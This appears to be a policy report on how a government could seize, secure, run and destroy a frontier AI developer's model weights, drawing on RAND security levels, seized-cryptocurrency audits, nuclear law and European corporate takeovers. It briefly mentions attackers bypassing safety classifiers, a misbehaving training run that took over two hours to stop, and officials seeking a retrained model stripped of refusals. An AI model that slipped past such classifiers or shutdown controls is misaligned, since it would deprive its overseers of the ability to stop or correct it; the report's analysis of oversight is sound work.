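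Officials would do better to have a list of copies before an emergency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect weights, and report large data centers, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs. Wasil and colleagues would station inspectors inside AI companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants. An inspector who had followed the inventory for a year would know about backups that a newly arrived team would not.

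An inventory of weights would not cover the developer's know-how, some of which people can share in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

### Leaving the weights in place or moving them

A custodian could take custody in place, leaving the weights on the developer's and cloud providers' machines and taking control of the keys, accounts and physical access. Or it could transfer a copy to a government site.

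| | Custody in place | Transfer to a government site |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if the custodian can take over the keys and accounts | Minutes to copy the final weights, but days or weeks for all the checkpoints |
| Risk of theft | The developer's insiders and security flaws remain | The move creates another copy and involves more people |
| Dependence on the developer's staff | High for as long as custody lasts | High during the move, low for storage, high again if the government runs the model |
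| Foreign data centers | The custodian needs the operator's cooperation, and perhaps the host country's | A copy can come home, but the foreign original stays where it was |

Transfer time depends on what the government wants to copy. The final weights take minutes, but a checkpoint also includes the data needed to resume training and is much larger. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint that stores three four-byte numbers per weight takes up 12 terabytes, and 200 checkpoints take up 2,400. Sending all of them over a 10-gigabit link would take about 22 days. They would also fit on eighty 30-terabyte hard drives, which technicians could fill in parallel in about a day and a half.

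Drives would probably be safer as well as faster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of security rules for models that the most capable states might try to steal. It confines each "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights, to a single building, and requires any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives. If the keys travel separately, a thief who takes the drives from the truck can't read them. The weights are more vulnerable before and after the journey, when people have to handle the keys and unlock the files.

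Copying the weights into government custody leaves the originals in place, so it only adds another copy until someone deletes the originals. A custodian should therefore secure the weights where they are first, and copy them elsewhere only if it distrusts the developer's premises or staff, or wants a protected copy in case someone destroys the others.

One control in the draft standard that would suit custody in place is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave, while the same link could carry about 60 answers of 2,000 characters every second. A large developer answers far more questions than that and would need a higher limit, which would protect the weights less. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it incredibly useful and cheap, and others thought it would be ineffective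 and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

The other control requires two authorized people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Under government custody, the custodian could appoint one of the two, so that the developer's employees could not copy the model by themselves. But the federal security guidance behind the rule warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. The custodian should require two people's approval to copy or unlock the weights, but let one person shut the model down.

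Foreign data centers are harder to control. An American order can bind an American developer, which can withdraw keys and stop replicas in other countries. But the data center's operator may be a local company that answers to local courts, and the host government might want the model for itself. The safest course would be to shut down the foreign replicas and withdraw their keys on the first night, before negotiating over the stored copies. Moving those copies might require paperwork, because American export rules can restrict shipments from one foreign country to another, as *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains.

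### How secure are developers and government sites?

Most discussions of how well a developer protects its weights use a scale of five security levels that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders, such as employees |
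| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND also lists the protections a developer would need at each level. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and far fewer people with access to the weights. SL4 requires four layers, isolated storage and output limits built into the hardware. SL5 requires eight layers, storage on a network with no outside connection, and supervision of anyone who approaches the stored weights.

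The scale is less precise at the higher levels. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

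In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. This was her impression from dealing with the companies, none of which had published a rating. Her task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A government that took custody in 2026 or 2027 would therefore probably find the weights in a building that a determined state could break into.

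Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities* (2026) and concluded that security was still falling further behind the spread of AI. No single company can handle the threats that developers face from states. The experts' ten most important priorities included confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights. Some of the researchers disclosed that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had influenced the recommendations.

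Current AI chips offer only part of the protection the draft standard calls for. Thiergart and colleagues note that some safeguards in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer around them, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs can resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

RAND wrote its scale for companies, and no government site has a public rating on it. The government already has some of what SL5 requires, such as guarded and shielded rooms for top-secret material, and the draft standard borrows many of its building rules from the intelligence agencies. The government's secure rooms could probably protect a set of encrypted drives better than any AI company could. Protecting a model while it runs there would be harder, because the government would depend on the same commercial chips as everyone else.

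The government also has better ways to vet people. Thiergart and colleagues describe five levels of background checks that a private company could carry out. Only people cleared at the top level could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and always in pairs. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without the government's help. But Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, where many technical staff are not US citizens. A custodian that required clearances from the first day might exclude the engineers who know where the copies are.

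### What happened to seized cryptocurrency

The US Marshals Service, part of the Justice Department, already holds cryptocurrency that the government has seized from criminals. Anyone with a copy of a bitcoin's secret key can move the coin, so the Marshals Service, like a custodian of model weights, has to worry about copies that the previous owner or an employee may have kept.

The U.S. Marshals Service held about $466 million of cryptocurrency in September 2021, according to a press release from the Justice Department's inspector general, DOJ OIG (2022). The full report of this early audit, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the United States Marshals Service's Management of Seized Cryptocurrency* (2022), found that the safeguards over storage and access were adequate. But the department's official tracking system could not handle daily management of the coins, so staff also used spreadsheets, which had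 no written procedures and contained errors.

Other agencies have had trouble too. TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Accurately Track and Safeguard Seized Digital Assets* (2025), a Treasury watchdog's report on the tax authority's criminal investigators, reached the conclusion stated in its title. DOJ OIG (2026) audited how three parts of the Justice Department, including the Marshals Service, keep track of their computer systems. The audit, released in June, started from the principle that the department cannot protect its systems without a complete and accurate list of them.

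Thieves have also taken coins after the government seized them. The Department of Justice's *Man Serving Federal Prison Sentence Charged with Theft of Forfeited Cryptocurrency* describes charges against a convicted man accused of withdrawing about $290,000 that had already been seized and forfeited to the government. If the allegation is true, legal ownership did not give the government exclusive control.

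In a larger theft in 2024, somebody took about $24.9 million from government-controlled wallets, according to Roberts (2026), in *U.S. Marshals Service under scrutiny after insider allegedly stole $25 million*. That same year the Marshals Service had given a Virginia company a $4 million contract to help sell some of its cryptocurrency. Competitors protested that the company lacked the right credentials and had a conflict of interest because it employed a former agency employee. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the award was not improper. In January 2026, an independent researcher alleged that the thief was a man reported to be the son of the company's chief executive.

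The FBI arrested him in March on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin. By then the alleged thefts had grown to more than $46 million (Bloomberg Law's *FBI Nabs Contractor for Allegedly Stealing Crypto From Marshals*). He had not yet been formally charged, and it was unclear whether he had worked on the contract himself or used his father's access (Tom's Hardware's *FBI arrests crypto thief accused of stealing $46 million from seized government*, 2026).

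Model weights would be harder to secure than cryptocurrency. The government can make every old key to seized coins useless by moving the coins to an address with a new key, but changing the key to a set of weights doesn't secure copies that someone has already decrypted. Stealing coins also lowers the account's balance and leaves a record on a public ledger, which the researcher used to trace them. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a custodian with poor logs might never discover the theft. The custodian will need a better inventory than a spreadsheet and will have to vet contractors as strictly as its own staff.

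### Who should hold them?

No existing body has everything a custodian would need. The table below compares five candidates, and its ratings are judgments based on what each one does now.

| Candidate | Clearance | Hardware | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratories | Strong | Large classified supercomputers, busy with other work | Strong in computing, with less experience of serving frontier models | Independent of developers, but under the president |
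| National Security Agency (NSA) | Strong | Probably substantial, mostly secret | Strong in security | Weak, because it could use the model itself |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Limited | Limited | Strong in testing models | Moderate, but it depends on developers' cooperation |
| Court-appointed private custodian | None at first | None | Would have to hire people | Strong, because it answers to a judge |
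| Cloud provider | Some cleared staff | Ample | Strong | Weak, because it may be the developer's investor, supplier or rival |

The Energy Department's laboratories are probably the best place for a government copy. They have protected nuclear weapons designs for decades, and they run large computers on classified networks. They also have some experience with commercial models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But a laboratory would need the developer's help to run an unfamiliar model, and its computers are also needed for other work.

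The NSA knows more than almost anyone about protecting secrets from foreign states, but its job also includes breaking into foreign computers. If officials had seized a model because it was exceptionally good at hacking, the NSA would have an obvious reason to use it. The public would find it hard to tell whether the agency was guarding the model or using it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests new models, is better suited to checking the custodian's work than to storing the weights itself. Its staff could examine the inventory and decide whether a fine-tuned or distilled version was dangerous enough to include. The center was built for testing and would need years to become a secure storage facility, and companies might stop sharing models with it if they thought it would later seize them.

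A judge could appoint a private custodian, much as courts do for disputed property. This would reassure a developer that suspected the government of political motives. But the custodian would start without secure buildings, cleared staff or suitable chips, and would have to hire contractors for nearly everything. Relying on contractors has caused problems for the Marshals Service.

Cloud providers could start fastest because they already have copies, machines and engineers. But they also have their own interests in the industry. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and builds its own models, and a finding by its researchers led to the June export controls on Anthropic. A cloud provider could still operate the machines under orders, as long as somebody else decided who could unlock the weights.

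The best arrangement would have the cloud provider and the developer keep the machines running, an Energy Department laboratory store a sealed copy, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation check the inventory. A judge could settle disputes. Wasil and colleagues argue that the government should make clear in advance what each agency is responsible for in an AI emergency, which would be especially important for a plan with this many participants.

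Cryptography can enforce part of this division. A technique called secret sharing splits a key into, say, five parts so that any three can rebuild it but two reveal nothing. The laboratory, the center, the court, the developer and the cloud provider could each hold one part. Suppose each holder had a 5 percent chance of losing its part to a thief in a given year, and that these thefts were unrelated. The chance that a thief would get at least three parts is about 0.12 percent:

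10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The real risk would be higher if all five holders used the same software or hired the same contractor. Splitting the key also protects only the stored copy, since the weights have to be unlocked while a model runs. But it would prevent the government from secretly opening that copy by itself, because the government would hold only two of the five parts if the court were independent.

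### Is one government store a richer target?

Putting the most dangerous models in one place could attract hostile intelligence services, and a single break-in could expose every model. Governments have lost control of dangerous software before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts attribute to the NSA. Attackers soon used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

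Whether a central store increases the risk of theft depends on whether it replaces the developers' copies or adds to them. Suppose five developers each have one frontier model and a 5 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 23 percent. A government store that held all five models and had a 2 percent chance of a break-in would be much safer, provided the developers no longer had copies. If they kept their copies, the store would raise the chance that any given model is stolen from 5 percent to about 6.9 percent.

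Thieves would try harder to break into a central store. On these numbers, it would still lose fewer models on average than separate stores unless its chance of a break-in rose above 5 percent. If the leading models are close in ability, it is better to compare that chance with the 23 percent chance of losing at least one model from separate stores, because a thief who gets one model gains most of what the other four could offer. But a break-in at the central store would be worse if the five models had different dangerous specialties.

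The objection is therefore strongest against a law that routinely collects weights while developers keep using them, as S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI testing, would allow. It is weaker against an emergency seizure of one model from one company, because that would concentrate very little. Even then, the government should avoid making an extra copy unless it has a specific use for it, and should store any copy it does make on a separate network from other seized models, with separate keys.

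## Who could run a seized model, and should it keep running?

Running a model for the public takes thousands of chips and several teams of engineers, while storing a sealed copy takes guards and a good lock. People can also misuse a public model for as long as it stays in service. A custodian would therefore have to decide which of the developer's models to keep running before deciding who should run them.

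Most of a developer's models should keep running, because officials would usually have no complaint about the older ones. Anthropic kept its older models running during the June 2026 controls.

The dangerous model should normally be unavailable to the public, but two groups might have good reasons to run it. Researchers need it to find out what went wrong and to test a repair. People who defend computer networks may want it to find flaws in their own software before an attacker with a similar model does. A few isolated machines and a short list of users would be enough for both groups.

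A hospital or power company with no substitute ready would need an exception to a shutdown, and the custodian could keep the model running only for such customers for a few weeks while they switched. A shutdown would achieve very little if a rival sold an equally capable model, because attackers would use that one. Officials would do better to issue an order covering both models.

### What it takes to run one

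Serving a model to millions of customers takes software as well as weights and chips. This software groups requests to keep the chips busy and sends each request to the right machine, and it can fail without stopping the service. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Anthropic's own engineers needed weeks to trace all three bugs, and people new to the systems would probably have taken longer.

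The operator would also have to maintain the safety classifiers, because attackers keep finding ways past them. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5 returned, and a custodian would have to do the same after each new bypass.

Finally, somebody has to be awake and have the authority to turn the model off. Even OpenAI's staff needed more than two hours to stop a misbehaving training run in September 2026.

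A crew of only 45 people could keep two people on duty around the clock for each of five jobs: hardware, serving code, classifiers, security and incident response. A week has 168 hours, so each job takes 336 hours of work, which nine people can cover at about 37 hours each. But if three of the nine on one team resign, the other six must work 56 hours a week, and if five resign, the remaining four must work 84. The team could fail much sooner if the first person to leave is the only one who understands how the system routes requests.

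### Four possible operators

The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has ever run a seized frontier model.

| Operator | How soon it could start | Main drawback | If key staff resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing staff under a conservator | The first evening | The people who let the danger develop stay at the controls | The conservator keeps fewer models running and tries to hire from rivals |
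| Government agency | Weeks or months, with the developer's help | Little experience of serving the public, and possibly its own use for the model | It depends on contractors and may have to shut the service down |
| Rival company | Weeks | It learns a competitor's secrets and gains the dangerous ability | It can replace them from its own staff |
| New public body | A year or more, unless Congress sets it up beforehand | No staff, chips or record | It has no reserves unless it has trained some |

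Only the existing staff could keep the service going on the first night after a seizure. The conservator could order them to run the model but could not make them stay. American courts don't force employees to keep working for an employer, and a statute requiring them to would be open to challenge under the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude.

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power AI researchers have. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A conservator might face a similar revolt, especially if staff thought the takeover was political. But some might stay because they shared the government's worries.

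Money would help, but probably not as a temporary raise like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, because much of an AI engineer's pay is in shares, which a takeover could make worth far less. The conservator should be able to guarantee cash instead. Promising $5 million each to a crew of 45 would cost $225 million, about 2% of the illustrative $10 billion takeover cost used earlier.

A rival developer has the most talent, and many of the seized model's engineers might go there anyway. But its interests conflict with the custodian's, because it could profit by running the model badly or by shutting it down and taking the customers. A rival would be a more acceptable operator for older models, whose methods it probably already knows.

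A new public body could be the most trustworthy operator if Congress created it years in advance. Rather than keep a full workforce, it could train a reserve crew of engineers on leave from several developers and practice taking over one model a year. Britain has shown that a government can recruit such people, since the institute it set up in 2023 to test AI models hired researchers from the leading laboratories, although serving a model to users is much harder than testing one.

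The most workable arrangement would leave the older models with the existing staff under a conservator and move the dangerous one to a small isolated cluster, where reservists would work alongside the developer's engineers. If the engineers walked out, the reservists would only need to know how to keep the cluster secure and how to turn it off.

### Takeovers outside finance

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress already created a power to take over one dangerous technology, and it treated nuclear material separately from the plant that uses it. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2138, if Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may recapture plutonium or enriched uranium and may also operate a plant. The implementing regulation, posted on CustomsMobile as *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*, lets the commission order its people into the plant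 for either purpose.

Two other sections apply in peacetime. Section 2236 lets the commission revoke a license, for example because the owner lied in the application or broke the license's terms. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it may take the material or run the plant before any of the usual hearings. If the public still needs the plant after a revocation, Section 2238 lets the commission take possession of it and run it for as long as that need lasts or until a new license takes effect (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2238*). The commission must pay for the use.

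An AI statute could copy this division, so that officials could lock up the weights or run the business without having to do both. The bargain behind it would be harder to copy, because a nuclear company accepts these powers when it applies for a license, and AI developers have no such license. Until 1964 the government also owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium and lent it out. The nuclear powers are largely untested, and there is no well-known case of the commission running a commercial reactor. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it sent experts to Pennsylvania, but the utility's staff stayed at the controls.

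European governments have more practical experience. In early April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's economy ministry put Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company, under a trustee. Gazprom had just said it was giving the company up, and an obscure new Russian owner had ordered its liquidation, which threatened German gas supplies. The ministry used the Foreign Trade and Payments Act to appoint the Federal Network Agency, which regulates gas and electricity networks, as trustee. The agency received the shareholders' voting rights and the right to replace managers, and brought in an energy executive, Egbert Laege, to run the company.

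Most of the staff stayed, but the company's main supplier was its former parent. In May, Russia imposed sanctions on the company and cut off its gas supply, so it had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices. Germany lent it billions of euros and renamed it SEFE. The trusteeship was due to end that September, but the government extended it under an energy-security law and took full ownership in November.

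Britain's takeover of British Steel also ended in public ownership. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe and had stopped ordering enough raw materials, and a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day. It allowed ministers to give the company orders and take over if it disobeyed. Ministers said they would make sure that any worker the owner fired for keeping the furnaces going could get their job back. Workers reportedly turned Jingye executives away from the plant that morning.

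The government bought coal and iron ore, two British Steel managers took over temporarily, and officials moved on site. The officials were still there the following March, according to the ministerial statement *British Steel* (UK Parliament, 2026). By then the plant was costing the government about £1.3 million a day, a figure auditors confirmed, compared with the £700,000 a day that Jingye had complained of (The Chemical Engineer's *British Steel is now owned by the public* (2026)), though the two figures may not measure the same thing. If the higher rate held throughout, the 15 months of government control cost about £600 million. A second act then let ministers nationalize the company on July 16, 2026, the day after the act became law (Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026)). Manx Radio reports that ministers also appointed a new leadership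 team.

The Dutch government took a much lighter approach at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that also had a Chinese owner, and got a worse result. On September 30, 2025, the economy ministry used the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no government had invoked since 1952 (Evertiq (2025)). Officials alleged that the chief executive was trying to move technology and assets abroad. For a year, according to Saha (2025), Nexperia needed permission to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions. The order did not put anyone from the government in charge.

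Nexperia's current leaders hold their positions because of a court ruling. According to the Dutch government (2025), members of Nexperia's board brought a separate case, in which judges suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and put the shares under independent management. The chief financial officer has run the company since then.

The European side accepted this, but the Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from headquarters in October 2025. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for silicon wafers and opening unauthorized bank accounts (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026). The owner, Wingtech, complained that headquarters had stopped sending wafers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). The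 split mattered because about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to the head of the Chinese arm in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China restricted exports from the Chinese plants, and carmakers worried about running out of chips.

The ministry suspended its order on November 19, 2025, after talks with Beijing. The order had been in force for 50 days. The court's measures remain in place, and the judges later ordered an investigation (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The Chinese arm has found other wafer suppliers. In November 2026, Wingtech claimed that the court's administrators wanted to leave it with the Chinese business and let outside investors take a majority of the rest, which it called expropriation (ABC Color's *La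 china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026)). The administrators deny planning to split the company but are looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A Chinese court has forbidden several Nexperia entities and executives to sell shares, assets or patents.

In all three European cases, the local employees kept working, and the worst problems came from suppliers or subsidiaries that the government could not command. A seized AI developer would have the same weakness if it rented chips abroad or had a foreign research office. A foreign office that held the keys to a set of weights could keep operating independently, as Nexperia's Chinese plants did. The order should therefore reach foreign staff and keys on the first night.

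None of the three companies has gone back to its owner. Two became state property, one after seven months and the other after 15, and nobody has agreed on how custody of the third will end. Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly since all the owners were Russian or Chinese and relations with their governments were poor. The governments that took custody also wanted to keep production going, whereas an AI custodian might want to stop the model from running. Even so, anyone who promises that custody will be temporary should explain why a model would be returned when these companies have not been.

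### The dispute over state control

Some people would welcome state ownership. Ackerman, who called for nationalization in October 2026, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. The argument applies even if the owners mean well, because the decision to run a model that could help kill thousands of people affects everyone, and voters can't remove a chief executive.

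Owners may also have financial reasons to keep going. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. The part it cannot cancel comes to roughly $41 billion a year, whether or not the company is training anything. A long pause would put a company with such bills under severe financial strain. The essay concludes that Congress should create a licensing system and a power to halt dangerous work, which would deal with this incentive without making the state the owner.

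Adam Thierer, who also criticized the AI Kill Switch Act, argues against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or government ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Congress accepted such an argument about plutonium and few people regret it. The danger of political control is a better objection. Millions of people ask AI models about elections, medicine and the law. An official who controlled the weights could change the answers by training the models further, and users might never notice.

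The government could also acquire a financial interest in keeping a model running. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a TIME interview in which President Trump, asked whether the government might buy stakes in the two companies, answered "I might". He pointed to the government's purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. A government that owned those shares would lose money every time it halted the company's work, and so would have the same conflict of interest that public control is supposed to remove.

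Supporters and critics of nationalization could still agree on a temporary custodian, since custody does not require ownership. Their agreement would depend on the custodian not interfering with the model. The best evidence on whether it would interfere comes from a dispute over a model the government was already using.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's contract prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

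On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. Officials said that Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused, and that the department planned to keep using the company's tools regardless of what Anthropic wanted (Michigan Public (2026)). Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

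Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of using the Act against Anthropic depended on what the government demanded. It could ask for the same Claude without the contract's limits, or for a Claude that Anthropic had retrained to accept tasks it would otherwise refuse. Officials needed the company's engineers for the retraining, but with the weights and some engineers of their own, they could have tried it themselves.

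The administration then apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare, and declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and told other contractors not to use it in their work for the department. But it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

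The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation under another statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military considered authorized and necessary (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to repost an ABC News story).

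Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

The military had a serious argument, because commanders need to know that a tool will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said a company can decline the government's business but should not become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument would also give the military a lasting reason to want the weights. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and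 could in theory send updates. Every developer can do that, so a department with this worry would feel safest with a copy that no developer could change.

The dispute shows that a department may want a model badly enough to threaten to compel its developer, and may see the developer's safeguards as the obstacle. It doesn't show that the Pentagon would seize a model to use it, since officials never publicly tried to take Claude's weights and eventually chose to do without the model. But the temptation to use a model would be stronger if the government already held it.

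### Limits on the custodian

A law could forbid any agency to use a seized model. It would need an exception for testing, which officials could stretch to cover real operations. It would also have to address copies already on classified networks, which an agency might claim to hold under an older contract.

Enforcing the ban in court could be difficult during a war. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a conflict. A judge might weigh a developer's complaint about forbidden use the same way. Congress could strengthen the ban by barring agencies from spending money on such use, because federal employees who knowingly violate a spending ban can go to prison.

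A seized model might find flaws in hospital software or the power grid before criminals did, and a total ban on running it would give up that benefit. The custodian could instead offer to search for flaws as a service. An agency or company would submit software that it owned or operated, the custodian would run the model, and only the list of flaws would leave the building. The custodian would have to reject any other software, because the applicant could use the list of flaws to attack it.

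Separating the custodian from potential users also offers limited protection if both answer to the president. If the Energy Department holds the weights and the Pentagon wants to use them, the president can order one to help the other. Even FHFA, which Congress meant to be independent, now answers to the White House. This presidential control is the main reason to give a court part of the key.

Logs of who used the model, when and for what would discourage casual misuse, provided the custodian kept them on machines the model could not reach. They would do less against misuse that senior officials had approved, so someone other than those officials has to read the logs, and some of the information has to become public. British ministers promised to update Parliament on British Steel every four sitting weeks. A custodian could publish similar reports on how many people had access and how many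 requests they made, and show the details to an inspector general and to members of both parties in Congress.

The European cases suggest that a fixed term is a weak limit if the government can extend it. Germany's trusteeship had an end date, but the government kept control under a new legal basis and then took ownership. The Dutch order was to last a year, but diplomatic pressure ended it after seven weeks, before anyone had settled who should control the company. Britain's 2025 act had no expiry date.

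The government's power to run a seized AI model should expire sooner than its power to keep the model in secure storage. Congress might allow 90 days of operation and a year of storage, and only a court or a new act could extend either. After 90 days, the custodian would have to turn off a dangerous model but would not have to return it. Officials who liked using the model could not keep using it by delaying a decision, and the developer could not get it back by waiting out the first deadline. Older models that nobody considered dangerous could return to the developer's control after the same 90 days.

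The statute would also have to say what happens at the end of the year and who decides. Officials should write down at the start what the developer must do to get the weights back, such as passing an independent security test. If nobody decided in time, the weights should stay sealed, because that is easier to reverse than returning or destroying them. Someone other than the custodian should decide, because the custodian may have grown used to having the model. Germany has a similar deadline for SEFE. The European Commission approved the company's rescue on the condition that the government sell most of its stake by the end of 2028. The Commission is responsible for enforcing that condition, and it doesn't own the company or gain anything if the sale is late.

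## Can seized weights be destroyed, and can destruction be proved?

Officials who decide that a model is too dangerous to return can keep its weights sealed or destroy them. Technicians can erase an encrypted copy in less than a second, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. This uncertainty affects whether officials should destroy the copies they know about.

### Erasing one copy

The main American guidelines on erasing data come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which revised them in September 2025 for the first time since 2014. The July draft of the revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), describes three methods:

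| Method | What it does | Who might still recover the data | Can someone reuse the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location an ordinary user can reach | Someone who can read the areas that ordinary commands miss | Yes |
| Purge | Erases the whole drive, usually with commands built into it | Nobody, even with the best laboratory equipment | Usually |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or otherwise ruins the drive | Nobody, even with the best laboratory equipment | No |

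Overwriting works poorly on flash drives because they have spare memory cells and move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, only 900 of which the user can reach. If it held a 900-gigabyte file of weights, overwriting could leave up to 124 gigabytes, almost 14 percent of the file, in cells the user cannot reach. A fragment of a model is of little use by itself, but a developer may keep the same file on many drives. If the fragments fell at random, 20 drives could together hold about 95 percent of the file. Overwriting each drive many times, once a common practice, adds very little protection.

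A drive's built-in erase commands can reach the spare cells, but the custodian has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. Destroying the drive avoids that problem if technicians do it thoroughly. Modern drives store data so densely that the draft advises against shredding or pulverizing them for all but the least sensitive data. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave the rest of its data readable in a laboratory.

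Cryptographic erasure may be the only practical way to destroy weights in cloud storage, because the developer has no direct access to the physical drives. A technician destroys the key and leaves the encrypted file in place, which makes the file unreadable unless somebody can break the encryption. Destroying the key usually takes a fraction of a second however large the file is, so a custodian could erase hundreds of copies that share a key almost at once.

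Destroying the encryption key works only if the developer encrypted every copy of the weights before storing it and the technician destroys every copy of the key. Suppose a developer has 500 encrypted copies under one key, and an engineer once saved an unencrypted copy on a test machine. Destroying the key makes the 500 unreadable but leaves the engineer's copy untouched. If a backup system has kept the key, all 500 can be read again. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* therefore warns against relying on this method when keys have been backed up, unless the organization is confident it knows where they all are. NIST announced that the final version (2025) clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

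The five-way key split suggested earlier for storage would make this more reliable. Rebuilding the key takes three of the five parts, so the encrypted copy would become permanently unreadable once three holders had destroyed theirs, provided nobody had kept the whole key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

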